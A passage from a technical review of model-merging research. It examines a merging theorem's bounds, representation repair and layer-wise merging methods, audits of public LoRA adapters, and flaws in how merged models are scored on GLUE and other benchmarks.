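The floor is correct. If a merged model were less than Δ/2 from each of the two farthest experts, those experts would be less than Δ apart. The merged model must therefore be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so the squared distance is at least Δ²/4, which is 25 when Δ is 10. The achievable value is close to 50, because d is in the thousands for a language model and the fraction is then almost exactly one half.

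The achievable value comes from Jung's theorem of 1901, which gives the radius of a ball large enough to hold any set of points with a given diameter. For example, if three experts are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10, the centre is 5.77 from each corner. The distortion there is 5.77², or 33.3, which matches the formula for d = 2. Any other point is farther from at least one corner, so 33.3 is the minimum. For two experts that are 10 apart, the minimum is 25. The difference contradicts the merging theorem's further claims that Δ²/4 is always attainable and that Δ alone decides whether a group can be merged.

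The proof also has a gap, because it places the merged model's hidden state at the centre of the ball for every input. A merge has only one set of coefficients, but the centre changes with the input. For example, it might be halfway between experts 1 and 2 for one sentence and halfway between experts 2 and 3 for the next. Treating each expert's responses to all the inputs as one point in a larger space repairs the proof. The achievable value for N experts is then Δ² × (N − 1)/(2N), or about 0.44Δ² for eight.

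A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that every weighted average of the experts has the same low training loss. If this held for all the tasks, averaging could not make performance on any of them collapse, so the assumption rules out the failure the theorem is supposed to explain.

Cao and colleagues use the assumption about loss to infer that averaging weights also averages hidden states. They cite *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the assumption usually holds. But Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that in models fine-tuned on different tasks, the loss did not stay low along the path between the models, even though hidden states averaged approximately linearly at every layer. The repaired proof needs only hidden states to average linearly, so it could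 do without the assumption about loss.

The evidence for linearity is fairly good, though it comes mostly from image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues compared the hidden states of weight-averaged models with the averages of the separate models' hidden states, and both the directions and the lengths nearly matched. *SyMerge* (2024) reports a similar check on ViT-B/32, where the directions stayed close for seven pairs of tasks at coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. But agreement in direction can be misleading, because most of a hidden state comes from the base model. For example, if the base state is (10, 0), an expected shift of (0, 1) and an actual shift of (0, −1) produce states with a cosine of 0.98, even though the shifts are opposite. Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by showing that the separate models' hidden states differ from each other much more than the merged model's states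 differ from their average.

One of their experiments counts against the idea that averaging distant hidden states destroys the information in them. They ran an image through two ViT-B/32 experts up to the ninth block, averaged the two hidden states, and passed the average through the remaining blocks of the base model. The averaged state supported both tasks, whereas each expert's hidden state alone supported only that expert's task. They also found that making the two fine-tuning tasks more similar had little effect on how linear the hidden states were.

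Even a correct version of the theorem would limit only hidden states. If the output layer uses only the first number of a hidden state, a shift of (0, 10) does not affect the output, while a shift of (−1, 0) could change the answer. The floor of Δ²/4 also applies to any single model, including one trained on all the tasks together. Yet joint training of ViT-B/32 on eight image tasks comes within two points of the separate experts. A model can therefore perform nearly as well as the experts even when its hidden states are far from some of theirs.

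The last part of the theorem uses rate-distortion theory, which relates the error in a reconstruction to the amount of information sent. According to this part, a model can get below the minimum distortion only if it receives enough information to identify the right expert, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits for eight experts. This condition is too strict, because if the experts form two tight clusters, one bit identifying the cluster already reduces the distortion a great deal. Still, a model can imitate different experts more closely if it has information about which task it is doing.

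### Correcting the merged model's representations

One repair method supplies that information. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, compare the merged model directly with each expert, using the representation that enters the output layer. Their *representation bias* for a task is the average absolute difference between the two:

bias = (sum of |merged − expert| over all images and all k numbers) ÷ (number of images × k)

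"Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging" studied the usual eight image tasks with fully fine-tuned CLIP models. It measured bias as the distance between the merged model's representations and those of the individual fine-tuned models. On ViT-B/32, plain averaging had the largest bias and the lowest mean accuracy (65.8%), followed by task arithmetic (69.1%). AdaMerging had the smallest bias and the highest accuracy (80.1%).

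This correlation is nearly inevitable. A merged model with no bias would give the same answers as its experts, so the bias is close to being a measure of the damage itself. It can also be measured only after merging, so unlike the merging difficulty score, it cannot be used to predict the damage beforehand.

Their repair, called surgery, is a more informative test. A small module for each task takes the merged representation z and subtracts a correction, W_up × ReLU(W_down × z). The module trains on unlabelled test images to bring the result close to the expert's representation. These are the accuracies for task arithmetic on ViT-B/32:

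| Task | Base | Expert | Merged | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 59.7 | 77.7 | 54.9 | 59.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.8 | 79.4 | 50.4 | 69.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 45.5 | 99.7 | 78.9 | 97.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32.6 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 87.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.5 | 99.7 | 97.3 | 98.6 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 60.7 | 96.1 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.3 | 75.3 | 55.2 | 63.8 |
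| SVHN (house numbers) | 31.4 | 97.5 | 80.2 | 87.0 |
| Mean | 48.0 | 90.5 | 69.1 | 80.9 |

On satellite images, surgery cut the bias from 0.30 to 0.13 and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The merged representation must still have contained the information needed for that task, but in a form that the output layer could not use. On cars, surgery restored accuracy only to the base model's level. Merging may have destroyed the finer distinctions between cars in earlier layers, and a correction at the end of the network cannot recover them. *SurgeryV2* (2024) extends the correction to every layer.

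Surgery requires someone to choose the right module for each image, so it does not produce a single model that handles all the tasks unaided. It therefore shows that much of the damage can be undone once the task is known, but the experts may still be impossible to reconcile in one model.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A method that does produce a single set of merged weights gives a harder test. RegMean chooses a matrix W for each layer that minimises

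Σ ‖W Xᵢ − Wᵢ Xᵢ‖²

where Wᵢ is expert i's matrix and Xᵢ holds the inputs that this layer receives inside expert i. If task 1's inputs all lie along (1, 0) and task 2's along (0, 1), one matrix can satisfy both experts perfectly by taking its first column from expert 1 and its second from expert 2.

But the merged layer never receives those inputs, because the layers before it have been merged too. Suppose the earlier layers turn task 1's input into (0.8, 0.6). The layer then adds 0.6 times a column that belongs to expert 2. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* introduces the term *merging covariate shift* for this mismatch. It measures the shift by comparing the means and covariances of the inputs before and after merging. In CLIP models, the shift rises steeply with depth.

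The paper's method, Chain of Merges, recomputes the inputs as it goes:

1. Merge the first layer with RegMean's formula. Its inputs are the raw data, so there is no mismatch yet.
2. Run sample inputs from every task through the merged layer and record what comes out.
3. Use these outputs as the inputs for merging the next layer, and continue to the end of the network.

A second component gives a task more weight in a layer when the layer's input features are more strongly correlated, on the theory that strong correlation is a sign of a task far from what the base model learned in pretraining. The table shows what each component contributes to mean normalised accuracy when LoRA adapters are merged.

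| Version | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 74.3 | 83.1 | 97.5 |
| Recomputed inputs only | 85.8 | 87.4 | 99.8 |
| Task weights only | 84.0 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| Both | 92.7 | 91.4 | 99.6 |

Recomputing the inputs helps on all three models, so some of the loss comes from errors that build up between layers. These errors are not the only cause, since weighting the tasks helps about as much on the image models. A larger shift also does not always mean more damage. The shift was greater in ViT-L/14 than in ViT-B/32, yet adapters for the larger model merged better with nearly every method. This comparison is rough because the measure does not adjust for model size.

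The results for single tasks matter most here. These are normalised accuracies for the eight ViT-B/32 adapters:

| Task | Task arithmetic | RegMean | Chain of Merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 82.0 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 74.0 | 64.1 | 87.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 49.0 | 36.3 | 90.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 41.9 | 50.5 | 92.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.5 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
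| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 71.6 | 77.0 | 94.5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.1 | 95.0 | 98.1 |

Every task that task arithmetic had ruined recovered to at least 90% of its expert's accuracy, but accuracy on scenes fell below the base model's. On six language tasks with Llama-3-8B, task arithmetic did worst on QNLI, where it reached 68.7% of the expert's accuracy. RegMean had already raised this to 98.6%, and Chain of Merges raised it to 100%.

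This is strong evidence against the claim that distant representations make collapse unavoidable. Every column used the same experts, so the distances between their hidden states were also the same, yet one set of merged weights still served all the tasks. Chain of Merges fits each layer to what the expert's matrix would produce from the shifted input. This can be quite different from what the expert originally produced, so the method isn't designed to restore the experts' hidden states.

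This evidence does not come from the adapters that collapsed in Cao and colleagues' experiments, and merging was easier here because each task kept its own output layer. Chain of Merges also needs sample data, and the ViT-B/32 results were obtained with 500 images per task. The mean fell from 92.7% to 76.9% with five images per task, and to 74.0% with 500 synthetic images per task.

### Reasoning traces that return

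Representational conflict can also change how a model behaves without lowering a test score. In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) trained two rank-16 LoRA adapters for Qwen3-14B, a language model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. One adapter was trained on medical text and the other on instruction-following examples. Zou then merged them, weighting the medical adapter by α and the instruction adapter by 1 − α.

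As α rose, the merged model began to write out its reasoning again, including phrases such as "Step 1" and reasoning tags, even when prompted not to. It followed instructions less well, while its medical knowledge held steady or improved. Zou proposes that pretraining creates directions in the hidden states that produce reasoning traces, that the instruction adapter suppresses them, and that the medical adapter reactivates them. He places the conflict in the last six to ten layers.

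The observation is plausible, but the evidence for this mechanism is weak. Zou reports that merging increases the traces by a factor of 3 to 15 compared with the instruction adapter alone. That ratio uses the result at α = 1, where the instruction adapter has a coefficient of zero, so the model contains only the medical adapter. At intermediate values, raising α also weakens the instruction adapter, which could by itself bring the traces back. The medical updates were also larger than the instruction updates throughout the network. Zou acknowledges that the training data, which came from a public medical collection, may itself contain written-out reasoning.

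The layer analysis compares hidden states when the same model receives a prompt that permits reasoning and one that forbids it. It doesn't involve the adapters. Two prompts that call for different outputs should lead to different hidden states near the output, whether or not any adapters have been merged.

Without any adapter, Qwen3-8B produced these traces in 98% to 99% of its answers to a plain prompt, but in only 1% to 2% when the prompt politely asked for the final answer alone. A stricter prompt that named the forbidden tags brought the rate back up to between 64% and 72%. A change of wording can therefore make the traces reappear without any conflict between adapters.

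Zou also removed one direction from the scores that a model gives to possible next words. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removing it reduced violations of the strict prompt from more than 80% of answers to less than 35%. The direction clearly influences whether the traces appear, but that model had no merged adapters either.

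## Sixth explanation: faulty adapters and misleading scores

Some losses that researchers report as interference may have other causes. An adapter can be faulty before merging, for example because it was trained on a different version of the base model. Scoring can also show a loss when the merged model still has the skill, or miss one when the skill is gone. There is good evidence for both problems, but they don't account for all the damage.

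### Auditing public adapters

Many merging studies train their own adapters, but users often download them from public collections such as the one on Hugging Face. Aharon and colleagues run two checks on a downloaded adapter before merging it:

1. The adapter's configuration file must name exactly the base model they are merging into.
2. The norm of the whole weight update must be greater than 1.0.

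Each check caught one candidate adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A code adapter had a norm of 0.02, so adding it barely changed the model. Another was listed as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Its norm was 46, nearly three times that of the largest sound adapter.

To estimate how common such faults are, they searched Hugging Face for adapters for two base models and drew 40 at random for each. Only 6 of the 80 (7.5%) passed, all for Llama 3.1. Eighteen failed to load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had updates close to zero. Pass rates for three other base models were between 7.5% and 12.5%.

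The 7.5% is closer to the chance that a carelessly downloaded adapter would suit the model at hand than to the share of public adapters that work. Nearly all the Mistral failures were adapters for version 0.1 or 0.2 of the model, while the audit targeted version 0.3. They may work well on their own versions. The checks are also crude. If the name check requires an exact match, it would reject an adapter trained on the same weights under another name. The norm threshold is less robust than the paper suggests, since one of its sound adapters has a norm of 1.07 and would fail if the threshold were 1.1.

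A quick test of behaviour can miss an adapter trained on a different base model, so it doesn't replace checking the base model. On ten short prompts, the adapter for Llama 3 changed Llama 3.1's next-word probabilities less than the working maths adapter did.

### What the wrong adapter did

Aharon and colleagues then measured how much the two faulty adapters affect a merge. They added different sets of adapters at full strength and tested each merged model on GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (programming). The scores are percentages.

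| Adapters in the merge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Four sound adapters | 61.5 | 47.6 |
| Four sound and the near-empty one | 61.2 | 47.6 |
| Four sound and the wrong-base one | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| Four sound and both faulty ones | 36.7 | 42.7 |
| Two sound (maths, general language) and both faulty ones | 49.1 | 40.2 |

The last row is the set they would have merged without an audit. It lost about 22 points on GSM8K, compared with about 9 for the four sound adapters. They attribute essentially all of the difference to the wrong-base adapter, because the near-empty one had no measurable effect.

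The adapter clearly did harm, but the mismatch may not be the reason. The adapter also had by far the largest update, and the earlier sections give several reasons why a very large update could spoil a merge. Aharon and colleagues never tested the adapter alone on GSM8K, nor did they test it with Llama 3, the base model it was made for. If it lowered the GSM8K score just as much with Llama 3, the mismatch would not be the cause.

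The last two rows of the table also show a sign of real interference. They differ only in whether the merge includes the non-faulty code and medicine adapters. Used alone, these adapters changed the GSM8K score by −2.2 and +1.6 points, but adding both to the other four lowered it by 12.4 points. The damage therefore depended on the combination and can't all have come from one faulty adapter.

Choosing sound adapters still mattered more than choosing a better merging method. Aharon and colleagues removed from each new update any output directions that earlier updates had already used. This raised the GSM8K score by about 2 points with the sound set and 3 with the unaudited one, while replacing the faulty adapters raised it by 11 or 12 points with either method. A study that compares merging methods on unaudited adapters may mostly be measuring how much one faulty adapter degrades each method's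 results.

Faulty adapters can't explain the collapses in Cao and colleagues' GLUE merges, because every expert did well on its own task before merging. The scoring is a more serious reason to doubt those results.

### Four sound adapters

The merge of these four public adapters was the earlier example of scores falling below the base model's. The adapters' separate scores help show where the damage came from. The merged scores come from Aharon and colleagues' main run, so the GSM8K score at full strength is 60.3 here rather than 61.5. They think a software update caused the difference.

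| Adapters applied | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Maths | 66.0 | – | 16.4 |
| Code | 68.5 | 59.8 | – |
| General language | 65.4 | – | – |
| Medicine | 72.3 | – | – |
| All four, coefficient 1 | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| All four, coefficient 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| Approximate standard error | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Without the single-adapter scores, the losses from adding all four at full strength would look like a typical case of uneven interference.

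But the maths and general-language adapters each lowered GSM8K by about 5 points when used alone. The changes from the four adapters used separately add up to −10.6 points, almost exactly the loss in the merge. Given the standard errors, the match is this close partly by luck. Still, the GSM8K loss can be explained without any conflict between adapters, because each one could have changed the score by as much as it did alone.

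The HumanEval result is harder to interpret. The merged model scored 15 points below the code adapter, so something else in the merge caused most of the drop. One of the other three adapters might have damaged programming ability by itself, but Aharon and colleagues did not test those three on HumanEval.

Halving the coefficients brought GSM8K back to the base model's level but left HumanEval 6.7 points below it. If the harm were proportional to the coefficient, GSM8K would have recovered only half its loss, so either the harm grows faster than that or the full recovery is partly chance. Chance is plausible because lowering the coefficient further, to 0.3, gave a score of 67.5, which is worse than the score at 0.5. The remaining HumanEval gap is also uncertain because it is only 11 problems out of 164.

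The small change on MATH-500 is weak evidence that the model kept its ability in competition maths. The base model solved only 15.4% of the problems, so even a total loss of that ability would have lowered the score by 15.4 points.

Results from a second base model show that a merged score can mislead on its own. Two adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 passed the audit. One is labelled as general language, but its file name indicates that it teaches the model to call functions. Alone, it cut the GSM8K score from 49.8 to 36.5, while the maths adapter raised it to 52.7. Merged at full strength, the two scored 44.7. Merging therefore removed more than half of the harm that the function-calling adapter does alone, but a comparison with only the base model would show just a 5-point drop.

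All these figures concern skills that the base model already had. Neither the code adapter nor the medicine adapter clearly improved scores on any of Aharon and colleagues' tests, so the merge had little new skill to lose. The study is good evidence that merging can damage a base model and that some of this damage comes from single adapters, but it provides very little evidence about why performance collapses on one expert's task and not on others.

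### Scores that equal a class share

On a test with two possible answers, a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly that answer's share of the test set. A score equal to one of these shares is therefore a warning sign. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists the shares for the GLUE validation sets. The largest class can serve as a floor, and a merged model's performance above it as a measure of what it can still do:

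lead kept = (merged − largest class) ÷ (expert − largest class)

These are the results for the averaged Qwen2.5-7B model, leaving out WNLI:

| Task | Questions | Largest class | Merged | Relative loss | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,043 | 69.1 | 82.5 | 4.2% | 79% |
| MNLI (support) | 9,815 | 35.5 | 86.1 | 5.1% | 92% |
| MRPC (same meaning) | 408 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 15.9% | 29% |
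| QNLI (answers a question) | 5,463 | 50.5 | 88.3 | 7.4% | 84% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40,430 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 28.2% | 0% |
| RTE (implication) | 277 | 52.7 | 88.1 | 2.0% | 95% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 872 | 50.9 | 94.5 | 1.6% | 97% |

Misleading scores can hide a collapse as well as create the appearance of one. Accuracy understated the damage to QQP and MRPC, two tasks in which a model judges whether two texts mean the same thing. QQP's relative loss was 28.2%, which left the merged model no better than a program that calls every pair of questions different. MRPC's relative loss was only 15.9%, but the model lost more than two thirds of its lead over a program that always gives the same answer.

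In Cao and colleagues' results, all five merges of Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 63.2 on QQP, and 13 of the 15 Qwen merges scored between 62.4 and 63.2. The merged models probably answered "not a duplicate" nearly every time. Accuracy alone can't prove this, because a model that wrongly labels ten non-duplicate pairs as duplicates but correctly identifies ten real duplicates gets the same score as one that always answers "not a duplicate". The scoring program might also have counted every answer it couldn't parse as "not a duplicate".

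The DARE merge of Qwen2.5-7B gives a stranger set of scores:

| Task | DARE merge | What a single fixed answer would score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.0 | 30.9 or 69.1 |
| MNLI | 27.0 | 35.5, 31.8 or 32.7 |
| MRPC | 31.6 | 31.6 or 68.4 |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 49.5 or 50.5 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 63.2 or 36.8 |
| RTE | 47.7 | 52.7 or 47.3 |
| SST-2 | 0.0 | 49.1 or 50.9 |

Three of the scores equal the share of examples in one class, and the RTE score differs from such a share by one question. The MRPC score matches that of a model that always labels the two sentences as different in meaning. Random guessing would have scored about 50% on MRPC.

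The two zeros need another explanation. Most likely, the merged model's output did not match any label that the scoring program accepted. It could have been gibberish, or a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as a full sentence instead of a single word. Guessing or always giving the same answer would have got some of the 872 film reviews right. Reversed labels would have too, because the expert's accuracy was 96.0%, and reversing its answers would still leave 4% correct.

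CoLA scores can be misleading to compare across papers because not all papers use the same measure. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives a correlation as the official measure, and a model that calls every sentence grammatical could score zero on it. Cao and colleagues measured accuracy instead, so their zero means that every answer was wrong or unreadable.

Wording could also affect the scores of the LoRA groups, which Cao and colleagues measured with ROUGE-L, based on overlap with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "positive" and the merged model writes "The review is positive". One of its four words matches, so precision is 1/4 and recall is 1. The usual form of ROUGE-L combines these as 2 × (1/4) × 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 0.4. The answer is right, but it would score 60% lower than an expert that wrote only "positive". The collapsed tasks in those groups lost between 63% and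 78% with averaging. Some of these tasks might have lost only their answer format, and reading a few dozen outputs would show whether they did.

### Why WNLI is a poor test of collapse

WNLI had the largest loss in most of the Qwen merges, so the case for task-specific collapse depends largely on its 71 validation questions. Each question replaces a pronoun in a passage with a possible referent, and the model must judge whether the new sentence follows from the passage.

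Wang and colleagues describe two oddities in the data. The training set has equal numbers of the two answers, but 65% of the test set is "not entailment". More importantly, some second sentences appear in both the training and validation sets, with opposite answers. For example, "The carrot had a hole" might follow from the passage in a training example but not from a slightly different passage in the validation set. A model that has memorised the training sentences will get the validation example wrong.

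Researchers have often avoided WNLI. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* leaves it out because models struggle to beat always guessing the more common answer. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) predicts the majority class for the whole test set and scores 65.1%. *WANLI* (2022) pools the training and validation questions for greater statistical power, which it could do because its models were not trained on WNLI. Cao and colleagues' experts were trained on it, so only the 71 validation questions are left for testing them.

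A model guessing at random would score as low as the averaged Qwen2.5-7B model less than once in a million attempts. Always giving the same answer can't explain its score either, unless four fifths of the validation questions have the other answer. The model must have told the two kinds of question apart to get so many wrong.

Reversed labels would produce exactly this result, and there is a plausible way for them to arise. In Hugging Face's *GLUE*, the copy of the benchmark that many researchers download, the labels are numbers. For RTE and QNLI, 0 means "entailment" and 1 means "not entailment". For WNLI the numbers are the other way round. If the experts learned to answer with these numbers, a merged model could understand a WNLI question correctly and answer it in the code of the other tasks. The last column shows what the averaged models would score if someone reversed their answers,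 assuming that every answer was readable:

| Model | WNLI expert | Merged | Merged, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.2 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5 | 12.7 | 87.3 |

The two larger models would match or slightly beat their experts. Reversal would also explain why WNLI's loss grew with model size, because a better model that uses the wrong code gets more questions wrong.

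This is a very good fit, but it isn't proof. Cao and colleagues do not say whether their models answered in numbers or in words, and the code would not matter if they used words. Memorised training sentences could also push a score below 50%, but that seems less likely because the experts trained on the same sentences and still got most of the questions right. The distances between the experts' hidden states give mixed support. The WNLI expert was among the farthest from the RTE expert, as expected if their codes are opposite, but the QNLI expert, which uses the same code as the RTE expert, was the closest of all seven to the WNLI expert.

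Retraining the WNLI expert with RTE's code and repeating the merge would directly test whether the opposite codes caused the collapse. If the collapse disappeared, the original failure would still count as interference in a sense, since adding the partners changed the answers. But the merged model would have lost a convention about how to answer, which a clearer prompt might restore. That result would also weaken the evidence for incompatible representations, because opposite codes alone would push the experts' last hidden states apart.

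### Controls for a sound measurement

Five controls would prevent most of these problems. The easiest is to report the base model's score, which Cao and colleagues do not do for their GLUE tasks. Without it, readers can't tell whether the base model would also score 63.2% on QQP. The base and merged models need the same prompt, because a different prompt format moved the base model's GSM8K score by about 11 points in Aharon and colleagues' tests.

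Researchers also need to test each adapter alone, at full strength to see whether it works and at its merge coefficient to measure dilution. To find out which adapter hurt performance on a task, they also need to test the other adapters alone on that task, and this test is missing for HumanEval.

A third control is to compare scores with chance level. For classification tasks, the class shares should appear next to the scores. Reporting recall for each class, the share of its examples that the model gets right, is even better, as *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) does for image tasks. A model stuck on one answer has a recall of 100% for one class and zero for the rest. Counting unreadable outputs would catch failures that recall can't explain.

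Tuning and testing need separate data, because the best of many settings looks a little better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones. Aharon and colleagues searched for coefficients on 200 training problems from GSM8K and kept the 1,319 test problems for the final scores. Their search allowed negative values and gave the maths adapter a coefficient of −0.5, which is consistent with that adapter lowering GSM8K scores when used alone. The tuned coefficients beat plain addition by 8.5 points on the tuning problems and 6.9 on the test problems, but simply halving all four coefficients scored higher on the test problems than the tuned coefficients did.

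The last control is to estimate each score's standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions. At a score of 50%, this is 5.9 points for WNLI's 71 questions and 0.25 points for QQP's 40,430. Yet an average over tasks weights the two equally, so one WNLI question counts as much as 569 QQP questions.

When two models answer the same questions, counting the questions that only one of them gets right is more informative than comparing their overall scores. McNemar's test does this, and *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) uses it to compare a merged model with its experts. Suppose merging breaks 20 of an expert's answers to HumanEval's 164 problems and fixes 5. The score falls by 9 points, which is only 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. But if merging made no difference overall, the 25 changed answers should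 split about evenly, and a split of 20 to 5 is three standard errors from even.

These formulas account only for randomness in the choice of test questions. Training and merging can add more. Aharon and colleagues ran the DARE merge of their four sound adapters twice and got 62.2 and 58.0 on GSM8K, a gap of about three times the standard error of either score. DARE drops weight changes at random, so the second merge may have dropped different ones. A merging method that involves chance needs several merges to give a meaningful average.

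## Whether the task, its partners or the merging method decides the outcome

Researchers disagree about what determines whether an adapter merges well. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim and colleagues argue that mergeability is a property of the adapter, so an adapter that survives one merge should survive others. On this view, practitioners should look for robust adapters. Zhou and colleagues argue that mergeability depends on the partners and the merging method, which implies matching the method to the pair. Cao and colleagues blame certain combinations of tasks, which they believe fail under every method, and this implies keeping those tasks apart. Nobody has yet varied the adapter, the partners and the method independently, and the evidence from all three groups is weaker on the disputed point than it first appears.

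### Giving robust adapters new partners

Rahamim and colleagues conclude that mergeability is mainly intrinsic to the adapter. They tested this on the PopQA adapters, each of which corrects one fact. They merged adapters that had a perfect mergeability score of 1.0 with partners that had low, middling or high scores. The perfect-scoring adapters gave the right answer about equally often in every case, and partners with higher scores did better.

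The experiment selected adapters that scored 1.0, meaning that all of their earlier merges with random partners had succeeded. Its finding that partners hardly affected them was therefore to be expected. Adapters that had succeeded in about half of their merges would have been a better test. If mergeability is intrinsic, their success rate should stay near one half with any group of partners, whereas if partners matter, it should vary between groups.

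The partners' scores also measure how well each partner retains its own fact after a merge, which may be unrelated to how much it interferes with other adapters. An adapter could retain its own fact in every merge and still cause other adapters' facts to be lost. The experiment may therefore have changed the partners without changing how much they interfere.

The size of the merges is another reason for caution, because the PopQA merges had about 50 partners and random groups that large are much alike. If a partner does 1 unit of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the harms add up, then 50 partners do 50 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, or 14% of the average. An adapter would then seem to fare about the same with every group, even if some partners were far worse for it than others. This would fit the earlier finding that the scores stopped predicting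 success when only five adapters were merged.

A comparison of methods provides better support for the claim. Using Qwen-2.5-3B, Rahamim and colleagues scored the same adapters under KnOTS, TIES and plain averaging. Adapters that scored higher under KnOTS also scored higher on average under the other two methods, and the KnOTS scores agreed more closely with those from TIES than with those from plain averaging. Some adapters do seem generally more robust than others in large merges, at least when each adapter holds a single fact.

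### Testing the effects of task and method

Cao and colleagues grouped the losses from their GLUE merges by task and then by merging method. They tested each grouping with analysis of variance, which checks whether group averages differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for task and 0.575 for method. For the LoRA groups, it was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for task and 0.987 for method. Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method.

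The losses they publish for the three Qwen2.5 models give a different result. There are 120 of them, one for each combination of model, task and method:

| Losses included | Variation explained by task | Variation explained by method | p-value for method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five methods | 45% | 14% | 0.002 |
| All except DARE | 88% | 0.3% | 0.97 |

The merging method clearly matters when DARE is included. This also holds across all eight base models, where the mean loss was 42% for DARE and between 21% and 24% for the other methods. The published 0.575 is hard to reconcile with these figures. Cao and colleagues say elsewhere that DARE is unstable, and leaving it out is defensible, but the conclusion then covers only four similar methods.

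Three of those four methods produce nearly the same model. On Qwen2.5-7B, averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP gave losses within four points of one another on every task. Counting them as separate observations exaggerates how certain the task effect is, so the tiny p-value shouldn't be taken literally. When DARE is left out, WNLI, whose test is doubtful, accounts for three quarters of the task effect, but task still explains 73% of the variation without WNLI or DARE.

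So the outcome depends heavily on the task. But this doesn't show that certain tasks are incompatible, because every GLUE merge combined the same eight tasks. WNLI would come out worst each time if its expert degraded with any partners, if one particular partner harmed it, or if its test were faulty.

The partners did change in the LoRA groups. The 25 groups had 200 places for 64 adapters, so an adapter appeared in about three groups on average. If the test pooled the groups, a strong task effect would mean that adapters tended to perform similarly with different partners, which would support Rahamim and colleagues. Cao and colleagues don't say whether the test pooled the groups.

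The three groups with published losses suggest that the method matters more for moderately damaged tasks than for collapsed ones. These are relative losses:

| Group and task | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), collapsed task | 78.0% | 78.6% | 70.8% |
| (b), collapsed task | 75.8% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| (b), another task | 30.0% | 57.5% | 39.1% |
| (c), collapsed task | 62.8% | 67.6% | 57.1% |
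| (c), another task | 15.2% | 40.7% | 32.6% |
| (c), another task | 8.3% | 35.5% | 4.5% |

None of the three methods in the table restored a collapsed task, but all three add or average the updates, with some trimming in TIES. Chain of Merges, which fits each layer to sample data, brought badly damaged image adapters back to at least 90% of their experts' accuracy. Nobody has tried it on the adapters that collapsed here, so "fails under every method" covers only the methods Cao and colleagues tried.

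### Replacing the collapsed task

Cao and colleagues also tried to prevent a collapse. In LoRA group (a), one of the eight tasks had lost 70.8% with TIES. They replaced its adapter with others that had a lower merging difficulty score, the measure based on distances between hidden states, and merged again. The worst losses in the two new groups were 17.8% and 19.1%.

The experiment produced this apparently large improvement by removing the collapsed task rather than improving its performance. The other seven tasks had lost at most 15.5% in the original merge, so omitting the collapsed task from the results, without merging again, would have lowered the worst loss by more than replacing it did.

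It is also unclear whether the merging difficulty score helped. If only a few adapters are fragile, most replacements picked at random would have worked as well. A fairer test would compare replacements with low scores against random ones. Moving the collapsed adapter into several other groups would be more informative still, because it would show whether the adapter collapses regardless of its partners or whether its original partners caused the collapse.

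### 190 pairs of image models

Zhou and colleagues varied the partners systematically by merging every pair of 20 image-classification tasks, 190 pairs in all, with five methods. They used two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and fully fine-tuned them on each task instead of training adapters.

Before merging, they computed 28 measures for each pair:

- five that compare the two weight updates as a whole, such as their cosine and the distance between them
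- seven based on effective rank, which is low when the two updates lie mostly along one direction
- six that compare the singular values and singular directions of the updates
- four that compare the models' activations on the same images
- six that compare gradients, which describe how fast a model's loss changes as its weights or its input image change

They combined the measures into a single score:

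score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₂₈m₂₈

Each m is a measure rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The weights w maximise the correlation between the score and the pair's normalised accuracy, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.

To test the score on new tasks, Zhou and colleagues held out one task at a time. They fitted the weights on the 171 pairs without that task and checked how well the score ranked the 19 pairs that included it. The table gives the average correlations over the 20 held-out tasks, with mean normalised accuracy for comparison.

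| Method | Mean normalised accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
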